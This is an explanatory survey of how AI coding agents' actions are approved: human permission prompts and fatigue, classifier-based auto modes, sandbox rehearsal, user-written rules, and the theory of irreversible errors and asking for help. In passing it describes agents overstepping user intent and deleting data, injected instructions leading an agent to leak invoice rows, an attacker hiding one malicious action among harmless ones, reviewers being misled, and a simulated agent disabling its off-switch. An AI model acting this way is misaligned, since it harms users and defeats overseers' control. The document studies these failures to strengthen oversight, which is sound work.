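Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so the 97% doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts. Testing whether they have requires showing them a command they should refuse.

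Anthropic paid a research vendor to test whether people approve dangerous commands in permission prompts. The 1,053 participants were professional testers who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did not run it, since only the text had changed.

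The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a language model that checks commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed 6 that they had blocked.

Both approvers therefore blocked 137 commands, and neither blocked 110. Using both would have stopped 943, only 6 more than the classifier alone, because testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If that rate is typical, asking a person about a command that the classifier has already allowed is worthwhile only when the remaining chance of harm exceeds 1.9%, with c and L as above. Six cases are too few for a precise figure, but the two approvers clearly weren't independent safeguards.

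The 13.6% may not apply to every reviewer, because the testers weren't protecting their own code and had little to lose. The danger was also visible in the text of the commands, which may have favored a classifier that reads commands. Anthropic does not report a false-block rate for either side of the comparison, and it was testing its own product just before making it the default. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the classifier missed 11% of the commands and asks for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

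Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

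### Approval fatigue

People get worse at reviewing as they answer more prompts. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. In the formula, when d falls from 17% to 5%, the minimum chance of harm that justifies asking rises from 0.6% to 2%. Each question may also make the reviewer less careful with the next, so the burden of asking is greater than the few seconds it takes to answer.

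Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what this could mean for an agent that chooses when to ask. The reviewer catches everything at first, but after a set number of reviews, its reliability drops by two percentage points with each additional review, to a minimum of 20%. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a reviewer who tires after 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the agent asked about every action, and 42% when it asked about 64% of them.

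An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough for the attack to succeed 40% of the time when the agent asked for approval of 88% of routine actions. The attack failed when the agent asked for approval of 26% of them. Turan assumed the shape of the decline and didn't measure it in people, so the simulation shows that asking less often can be safer, but not how much less often an agent should ask.

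Users also respond to the prompts by switching them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. About 43% of active command-line users had a rule allowing any command run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows nearly everything. For many users, then, the realistic alternative to a classifier is no review.

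### What the reviewer gets to see

Even an attentive reviewer can't catch a harm that the approval request doesn't show. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved both the tool and the recipient, but granting it would break the user's restriction. Approving each step therefore doesn't certify the whole workflow.

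Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt:

- With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action, they approved 43.3%.
- With the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well, they approved 32.5%.
- With the same facts arranged around a statement of what the steps would do together, they approved 24.2%.

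The catch rate d rose from 45% to 76%. Most of the gain came from adding information. The last improvement may have been chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference ran from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fullest prompt, compared with 16 with the simplest, and approval of harmless requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

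These volunteers did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably in part because half of the requests they saw were unsafe and the sessions lasted only about 20 minutes. A developer who sees one dangerous command in a thousand has less reason to expect one.

### A classifier as the approver

Auto mode hands the approval to a second model. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions have started in this mode by default on every plan since version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains how it sorts actions:

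1. Reading and searching go ahead without a check, as does anything the user's own narrow rules allow.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because the user can review them through version control.
3. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier.

The classifier first answers yes or no without reasoning, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, it evaluates the action again with step-by-step reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue for the action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier directly. But the classifier also can't check where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up that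 ID or invented it.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user.

The second stage greatly reduces false blocks but lets more harm through. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the full system blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the first stage alone missed 6.6%, and the full system missed 17%. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

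In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize the agent to overwrite the project's history. This supports the argument in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) that people have to remain involved because a model can't reliably infer what the user never specified. The testers in Anthropic's study had no private knowledge of what the user wanted, which may make people look less useful than they are.

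Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks with a clear goal but unclear scope or risk. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all the changes were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier. Even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the harder tasks. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a project has unsaved changes, so the figures may be out of date.

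The catch rate therefore depends on the test as well as the approver. The table shows how high the chance of harm must be in each case for asking to be worthwhile, if c = 1 and L = 1,000.

| Approver and test | Share of harm caught | Asking pays above |
|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 2.0% |
| All testers in Anthropic's study | 13.6% | 0.74% |
| Auto mode on ambiguous tasks | 19% | 0.53% |
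| Volunteers with a short description | 45% | 0.22% |
| Volunteers with the combined effect | 76% | 0.13% |
| Auto mode on 52 real oversteps | 83% | 0.12% |
| Auto mode in Anthropic's study | 89% | 0.11% |

In practice, running a classifier check involves a much smaller loss than interrupting a person, which lowers its cutoff further. If the loss from a check is 0.01 in these units, the check is worthwhile at d = 0.89 whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.001%. It then makes sense to check almost every action that could do damage.

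OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewing model. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer allowed 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After the seven denials, the agent found a safer way four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overstepping, but Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating it as a guarantee of security, because testers found ways to mislead it.

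### Running the command before judging it

An approver that reads only the text of a command often can't tell what the command will do. Developers commonly run "make clean" to delete temporary build files, but a file in the project defines what the command deletes. It may remove only the build folder in one project, and the source code and its history in another.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, present a system called Caper that runs the command first and judges its effects:

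1. Caper saves a snapshot of the sandbox in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected, and withholds the output from the agent.
3. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read, and which network connections it attempted, and condenses this into a short report.
4. A language model compares the report with the user's task.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

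Wu and colleagues tested Caper on the 682 tasks in SABER (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) that need only shell commands. SABER is a benchmark that places agents in realistic software projects and evaluates their actions. The danger may come from instructions planted in a file, from the agent's own choice of a risky method, or from a request that the project's files show to be unsafe, such as one to reset what turns out to be the production database.

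They built a second benchmark with 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task is paired with a harmless one that has the same request and command, so blocking the command in the harmless task counts as a false block. The table includes YoloFS, a file system that Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. YoloFS shows the agent the changes after each command and holds them back for the user's final review.

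| System | Harm on SABER | Harm from hidden tools | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | none |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | none |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode had the lowest SABER harm rate of the six rival systems. Wu and colleagues had corrected SABER's scoring to remove false alarms, but Caper also led under the original scoring, with 9.0% against 16.0%. The fairest comparison with auto mode is Caper inside Claude Code, where both systems used the same agent and approving model. There the harm rate fell from 14.8% to 10.0%, a smaller drop than in the headline figures. The approver was an OpenAI model, so the test doesn't measure auto mode with Anthropic's own classifier.

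The twins give the clearest evidence that observing effects helps. Without the report, Caper's approver wrongly blocked 61.8% of them. When a model predicted the effects from the code, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. With observed effects, it blocked only 1.0%, and harm was 7.8%. However, the report didn't make up for poor judgment. A weaker approver blocked far fewer twins with the report, but allowed harm in 33.3% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 25.5% without it.

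The judgment also has to come from outside the agent. With YoloFS, the agent could see and undo its own changes, but in 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks it undid nothing, and 33 of those ended in harm.

### Effects that cannot be rehearsed

Restoring a snapshot undoes changes to files in the sandbox, but it can't recall an email, reverse a payment, or restore data on another company's server. Caper disconnects the network for this reason, so its report shows that a command tried to contact a server but not what the server would have done. At PocketOS, Caper could have reported an attempt to contact Railway, and the approver could have read the deletion request in the command. But running the command in the sandbox wouldn't have revealed that the deletion would also destroy the backups.

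A single trial run can also miss some local effects. A program may behave differently at another time, or wait until it is outside the sandbox before doing damage. An attacker could also divide the harm among several commands that each look harmless. Wu and colleagues didn't test Caper against attackers who adapt to it in these ways. Rehearsal therefore works best for commands that change local files, which a backup could often restore anyway, and worst for actions on outside services.

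### Rules that people write in advance

People can decide beforehand what an agent may do instead of approving each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared three arrangements in a study of 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond them.

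One group approved or denied each action. A second group decided only the ten actions that a model had passed to them, which included all seven oversteps. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The group with rules blocked the fewest oversteps, about 40%, compared with 60% for people who approved every action and 54% for those who worked with the model. After adjustment, the rules group trailed those groups by 20.1 and 14.5 percentage points respectively, though the 14.5-point gap wasn't statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple tests. Rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but didn't reliably reduce the total time people spent, including time writing the rules.

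The rules did little because most of them left the decision for later. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The assistant carried out 148 oversteps in this group. People had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 went through automatically. Even for private information, where a "never" rule would have blocked every overstep and no necessary action, 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

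People with "ask" rules also approved 67% of the oversteps they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. The cause of this difference is unclear because each person's rules determined which actions that person saw. The study also used a simulated day with no real money or data at stake, and its four categories were broad. Yan assigned some of the later participants to the rules group without randomization, but the result was similar among the earlier, randomized participants.

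### Approving actions or approving rules

A firm rule applies as strictly to the thousandth action as to the first, and people can write it when they aren't in a hurry to finish a task. In Yan's study, "never" rules stopped all 31 oversteps they covered. They also blocked 11 necessary actions, because a broad category can't separate a useful deletion from a harmful one. Broad "allow" rules, like those of the Claude Code users who allowed every Python command, have the opposite fault of permitting harmful actions along with useful ones.

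Approving each action lets the reviewer consider the exact target and the current circumstances, but only if the reviewer is paying attention and can see the likely effects. It works best for a small number of decisions. Rules are better when an action's type and target are enough to tell whether it is acceptable. For example, a rule might always allow the agent to list volumes but never allow it to delete one in production. Yan suggests building narrower rules from experience, such as by offering to allow messages to a recipient the user has repeatedly approved, while still asking about new recipients.

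A classifier can approve or reject most of the actions that no rule settles, preferably using a report of their effects from a trial run when one is possible. People can then concentrate on the cases where a mistake would be serious and they have information the model lacks, such as whether anyone still needs the data.

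## Irreversible errors and asking for help

A reviewer's attention matters most for mistakes that nobody can put right afterwards. But "irreversible" is a loose word. Sunstein notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. PocketOS, for example, recovered its data but not the 30 hours it lost. For a licensing rule, it helps to ask whether anyone can restore the state before the action, what that would cost, how long it would take, and which options the action removes for good.

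### Degrees of irreversibility

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of software agents into five classes:

- **No effect:** the action changes nothing outside the agent.
- **Restorable:** the agent can put back exactly what was there.
- **Compensable:** a further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost.
- **Hard to recover:** recovery takes another person, an outside process or unlimited effort.
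- **Irreversible:** nothing can recall the effect or make up for it.

The PocketOS deletion was hard to reverse because recovery required Railway's help, but an agent that didn't know about the offsite copies should have treated the deletion as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi's system treats any action it doesn't recognize as irreversible.

Exact restoration has three requirements. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. Four common actions meet these requirements to very different degrees:

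| Action | Can the earlier state return? | Cost and time | What may be gone for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Yes, if the backup is complete and the agent can restore it | Usually minutes | Changes made since the backup |
| Sending an email | No, but a correction can follow | Little, if the correction arrives before the reader acts | The privacy of the contents |
| Making a payment | Only if someone stops it in time or the recipient returns the money | A fee, and perhaps days | The money, if the recipient refuses |
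| Publishing a secret | No | No price buys secrecy back | The secrecy |

Researchers disagree about whether sending an email is irreversible. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, class it as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. A correction repairs a wrong meeting time but not a leaked medical record, so the class depends on the contents as well as the tool. Likewise, a company can replace a published password before anyone uses it, but it can't make a published customer list secret again.

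Undoing an agent's action can erase work that others have done since, or fail to recover everything that was lost. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, let a second writer change another paragraph, and then restored the saved copy. This erased the second writer's work every time. Merging the versions preserved it, but when both edits were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the conflict unresolved. In a database test, dropping a table the agent had created returned the database to its exact earlier state, but also destroyed a row that someone had since added. Reopening a closed browser tab recovered unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three recovered text from a rich-text editor.

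These tests show that an undo command is poor evidence that an action is reversible. They were small, used made-up files, and were chosen to find weak points, so they don't measure how often recovery fails. An agent's claim that it can undo an action rests on assumptions, and a successful trial restore would be a reasonable certificate for that claim.

Sorting actions this way doesn't necessarily reduce the number of questions. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded attack-free runs through a gate that triggers a question before any action that is compensable or worse, and before the agent contacts an unapproved destination after reading data. The gate would have triggered 1,904 questions, compared with 1,895 for a rule that triggers one before every write. In the 29 attacks where they could identify the harmful action, the gate would have triggered a question before every such action,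 while the simpler rule would have done so in 18. The 11 additional questions all came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak.

### Measuring what an action rules out

Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to measure irreversibility without listing every kind of damage. One measure is the reachability of an earlier state, which in its simplest form is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get back to it. The penalty for an action is then:

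1 − reachability of the earlier state

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out the main weakness of penalizing an agent only for losing the ability to return to its starting state. Any action that rules out a return gets the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred, so after breaking the first vase it has no reason to spare the others. Their alternative averages the loss of reachability over all states, so each further broken vase adds to the penalty. They subtract the penalty from the reward instead of banning irreversible actions, because some tasks require them, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette.

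The other main approach asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of extra goals and penalize the sum, over those goals, of:

|value attainable after the action − value attainable after doing nothing|

A robot that breaks an expensive machine becomes less able to achieve every goal that needs the machine, including goals its designers haven't thought of yet. In one simulated grid world, five randomly generated goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would have been stuck.

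This measure can miss delayed effects. Suppose the agent will be shut down in two steps unless it disables its off-switch. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so its prospects look almost the same either way. With the discounting that Turner and colleagues used, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown. Their agent did disable the switch when it compared only one step ahead. Comparing longer sequences fixes this, but requires a model that predicts their outcomes.

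Both measures come from small simulated worlds, and an agent with open-ended software tools has no such model of its environment. As a more practical substitute, *POLAR* (2026) searches for a sequence of tool calls that would undo or compensate for the proposed call. It lowers the score for whatever the compensation fails to recover, and gives a score of zero to any action with an external side effect.

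### Why trial and error fails

An agent that doesn't know which actions are irreversible can't safely find out by trying them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one of two untried actions leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand.

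Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step in Heaven and 0 in Hell, and chooses the first of its two actions with probability q. It ends up in Hell with probability 1 − q if that action leads to Heaven, and with probability q if it leads to Hell. One of these probabilities is at least one half, so for any q there is a world in which the agent loses, in expectation, at least half the reward it could have received after the first step. A better algorithm doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence until it has made the choice.

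Most of learning theory avoids the problem of irreversible errors. Some results assume that the agent can recover from any state, or that it returns to the start after each attempt. Others judge the agent only on how well it does from the state it has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because no action there is better than any other. Kosoy (2019) adds in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that traps, states that permanently lower what the agent can achieve, eventually catch any algorithm that encounters them and keeps exploring at random.

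Asking for help after a mistake works only if the helper can undo it. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognize when they were stuck, for example after pushing an object off a table, and to request a reset. On object-handling tasks, the robots needed only about 100 resets in 3 million training steps. This approach works because someone can put the object back, but an agent that might destroy the only copy of a database has to ask before it acts.

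### An advisor who avoids traps

Kosoy proved that asking beforehand can be enough. The agent may hand any decision to an advisor, who then acts in its place while the agent watches. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It then proceeds as follows:

1. At regular intervals, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, favoring the more probable ones, and plans as if it were true.
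2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent acts.
3. If not, it lets the advisor act, and updates its beliefs from what the advisor does and what happens next.
4. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a set threshold.

If one remaining hypothesis is that a folder holds shared results and the advisor would never delete it, the agent leaves the decision to the advisor. As in Bengio and colleagues' cautious rule, a single plausible hypothesis can block an action, but here nobody has to specify harm because the agent relies on what the advisor would or wouldn't do.

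The proof assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list and that the advisor never enters a trap. It also assumes that the advisor has at least a small, fixed chance of taking the best long-term action. The agent can therefore do better than an advisor who is always safe but usually mediocre.

Let H be the agent's planning horizon, roughly the number of future steps it cares about. Kosoy shows that the agent's total loss, compared with the best possible policy, grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the number of handovers to the advisor grows roughly as H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the bound on the loss grows by a factor of 1,000 and the number of handovers by a factor of 10. The loss per step and the number of handovers per step therefore both shrink as the horizon grows.

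According to MIRI's *New paper* (2019), a summary from the research institute where Kosoy was an associate, the same protection covers harmful self-modifications, since they are also traps. The protection is only as good as the advisor, and the human reviewers in the previous section fell far short of never approving a harmful action. The result also applies only when the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite, whereas a real agent may never see exactly the same situation twice.

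### A mentor for unfamiliar situations

Plaut and colleagues remove the limit on the number of states. Their agent can ask a mentor what the mentor would do in the current situation, and it learns when it needs to ask.

This requires an assumption they call local generalization, that advice from one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. They treat each situation as a point in an n-dimensional space. If the agent follows advice from situation s′ in situation s, its chance of avoiding catastrophe can change by at most a constant times the distance between s and s′. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.

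At each step, a prediction routine trained on the mentor's earlier answers proposes an action. The agent looks for a past situation, within a set distance of the current one, in which the mentor chose that action. If it finds one, it takes the action; otherwise, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to keep the predictions accurate.

For a run of T steps, Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total shortfall from the mentor's reward and its number of questions both grow no faster than about:

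T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

The exponent is below 1, so the average shortfall and the rate of questions both fall toward zero as runs get longer. The shortfall is relative to what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so an agent that ends up in Hell gets no credit for doing its best there. The agent's total extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run also falls toward zero, because longer runs use a stricter definition of "similar".

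The agent has to ask for help much more often in high dimensions. The formula implies that the fraction of steps on which it asks falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions. Ignoring constants and smaller factors, after a million steps the agent would have asked on about 3% of them if n = 1, 53% if n = 10, and 93% if n = 100. The fraction rises because the agent has to learn about every region of the space from the mentor, and the number of regions grows exponentially with n. Examples collected beforehand could reduce the questions considerably, but the proof doesn't cover that case.

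Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and its assumptions are demanding:

- The agent measures the distance between situations perfectly, so it always recognizes an unfamiliar one. No existing method can do this reliably.
- It observes everything relevant about its situation.
- It knows a limited set of policies that includes the mentor's.

The PocketOS case would have broken the first two. The agent hadn't seen that staging and production shared the volume. An agent that compared only names and commands might well have judged the deletion similar to other staging cleanups and not asked for help. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but this agent, unlike Kosoy's, is guaranteed only to approach the mentor's performance, including any mistakes.

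### The value of waiting

Sometimes the agent can wait until it knows more. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, worked out the value of waiting when developing land would permanently destroy a natural area. Preserving the land lets the owner develop it later, so preservation has an additional value when the owner expects to learn more about the benefits.

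Suppose an irreversible action gains 10 with probability 0.7 and loses 20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth:

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

This is positive, so a rule that compares only acting and refraining would permit the action. But suppose the agent can wait until it knows which case it is in, at a cost of 1. It then acts only if the action is harmless, which is worth:

0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6

Now suppose the harm can be undone for 2, with no other loss. Acting at once is worth:

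0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 6.4

Being able to undo the action reduces the loss, here from 20 to 2, so acting at once is now better than waiting. The break-even undo cost is about 3.3, by the same arithmetic as for asking a perfect reviewer.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) defines the value of keeping the option open as the expected value of deciding with the information, minus the value of the best decision without it. In the example, that is 7 − 1 = 6, before subtracting the cost of waiting. This value can't be negative, because the decision maker can ignore the information, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion.

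But waiting is useful only if the agent learns something. If it postpones a deletion until tomorrow and checks nothing in the meantime, it has held up the work and knows no more than before. Waiting must also leave the agent's options open, and it may not if the disk is failing.

Designers can often gain more by making actions reversible than by making agents wait. Zhai and colleagues argue that better tools can make a completed action easier to undo, but a better planner can't. *Parallax* (2026), for example, describes a system that saves a snapshot of local data before each destructive action. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions does something similar for storage volumes.

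An undo window helps only if someone notices the mistake before it closes. Suppose that in the example the harm reduces the payoff by 2 if it is undone within the window and by 20 otherwise. If a share m of mistakes is not noticed in time, acting immediately is worth 6.4 − 5.4m, which is less than the 6 from waiting when m exceeds about 7%. An agent that relies on the window should therefore check the result of its action, or tell someone who will, while there is still time to undo it.

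## How the evidence required should rise with irreversibility

When an agent can neither undo an action nor learn more by waiting, it needs stronger evidence that the action is harmless. The simplest rule is to hold the expected loss constant, so if the possible loss is ten times larger, the agent may accept only a tenth of the probability of harm.

The threshold rule already requires more evidence for less reversible actions. If the agent can ask a reliable reviewer, it acts alone only when the expected harm, (1 − p)L, is smaller than the loss from asking, c. With c = 1, the chance of harm must be below 1% when the loss would be 100, and below 0.1% when it would be 1,000.

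Irreversibility matters because it raises L. Suppose a mistake loses D if it is permanent and u if the agent undoes it, and the undo fails with probability f. The average loss from a mistake is then:

L = (1 − f)u + fD

Suppose a mistake causes a loss of D = 100,000 if it isn't undone and u = 2 if it is. If the undo always works, the expected loss from a mistake, L, is 2, and the agent may accept up to a 50% risk of making one. If the undo fails 1% of the time, L is about 1,002 and the limit falls to about 0.1%. If there is no undo, the limit is 0.001%.

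### How aviation sets the bar

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a similar scale for aircraft systems. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced guidance from 1988, sorts failures by their effects and gives each class a target:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins, discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
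| Major | Significantly reduced margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The allowed probability of failure falls by a factor of 100 from each severity class to the next. If the expected loss is the same in every class, a catastrophic failure counts as a million times as bad as a minor one.

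The one-in-a-billion figure, though, came from rough accident statistics, not from a judgment about how bad a crash is. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. Checking that total across every hazard proved impractical, so they later assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 potentially catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, one in a billion hours. This error budget depends on the count of 100, and nobody has a comparable count of the ways an agent with open-ended tools could do permanent damage.

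The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion on its own. With very few exceptions, no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however improbable, and several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The calculation also isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### Why testing can't reach the target

Suppose a system fails with probability r in each trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − r)^n, which drops to 5% when r is about 3/n. A clean record of n trials therefore puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

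By this rule, the aviation target requires about three billion flight hours without a failure. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the example of a fleet of 100 aircraft that flies about 10 million hours in its service life. Collecting the evidence would take the full service lives of 300 such fleets, but the manufacturer needs it before the aircraft carries passengers.

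Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did the calculation for a slightly different target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough. For six programs with records of such fixes, finding the last bug that had to be removed would alone have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

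They allow one exception, for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. The exception doesn't cover a flight computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second, but it could cover an agent that deletes one volume a week. If a simulated deletion takes ten seconds, 1,000 computers can run three million of them in a little over eight hours, and if none failed, that would put the failure rate below one in a million.

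That rate applies only to situations like those in the simulator. Suppose one real deletion in 1,000 involves something the simulator lacks, such as a volume that staging shares with production. The agent could fail in every such case and still pass all three million tests. Its real risk would then be 0.1%, a thousand times the apparent limit. Someone also has to judge correctly whether each simulated deletion was harmless.

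Above some level of severity, then, the agent needs a different kind of evidence, not just more trials. With c = 1, a clean record of n representative trials supports actions with losses up to about n/3. Three thousand trials are enough for a loss of 1,000, but a loss of a million would require about three million. Littlewood and Rushby think testing can provide strong evidence for failure rates down to about one in 10,000, and Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest".

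Aircraft regulators also require stronger evidence for more serious failures. Where a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance". They check that the requirements are complete and correct, that the design meets them, and that one fault can't spread through the system. These checks must be more rigorous when the possible failure is worse. For a minor failure, an appraisal of the design and installation is usually enough, but a catastrophic one normally requires a detailed analysis of how the system could fail and a calculation of how often.

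### The probability that a component is perfect

A formal proof is another kind of evidence that doesn't depend on counting trials. But it also enters the calculation as a probability, as Littlewood and Rushby show. They ask how likely a component is to be perfect, meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters. A valid proof is good evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, since the specification may be wrong.

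Their work began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it is free of faults, and regulators required it to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might plausibly claim its design is perfect.

Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary programs would underestimate how often both fail, because programs tend to fail on the same difficult cases. Programs written by AI do too. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among five such programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently.

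Perfection avoids this problem because it isn't a matter of individual cases. A backup either has a flaw or doesn't, and a flaw in the backup doesn't make today's case any harder for the main system. Littlewood and Rushby cautiously assume that a flawed backup fails every time the main system does. If the main system fails with probability p_A and the backup is imperfect with probability p_B, then:

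P(both fail) ≤ p_A × p_B

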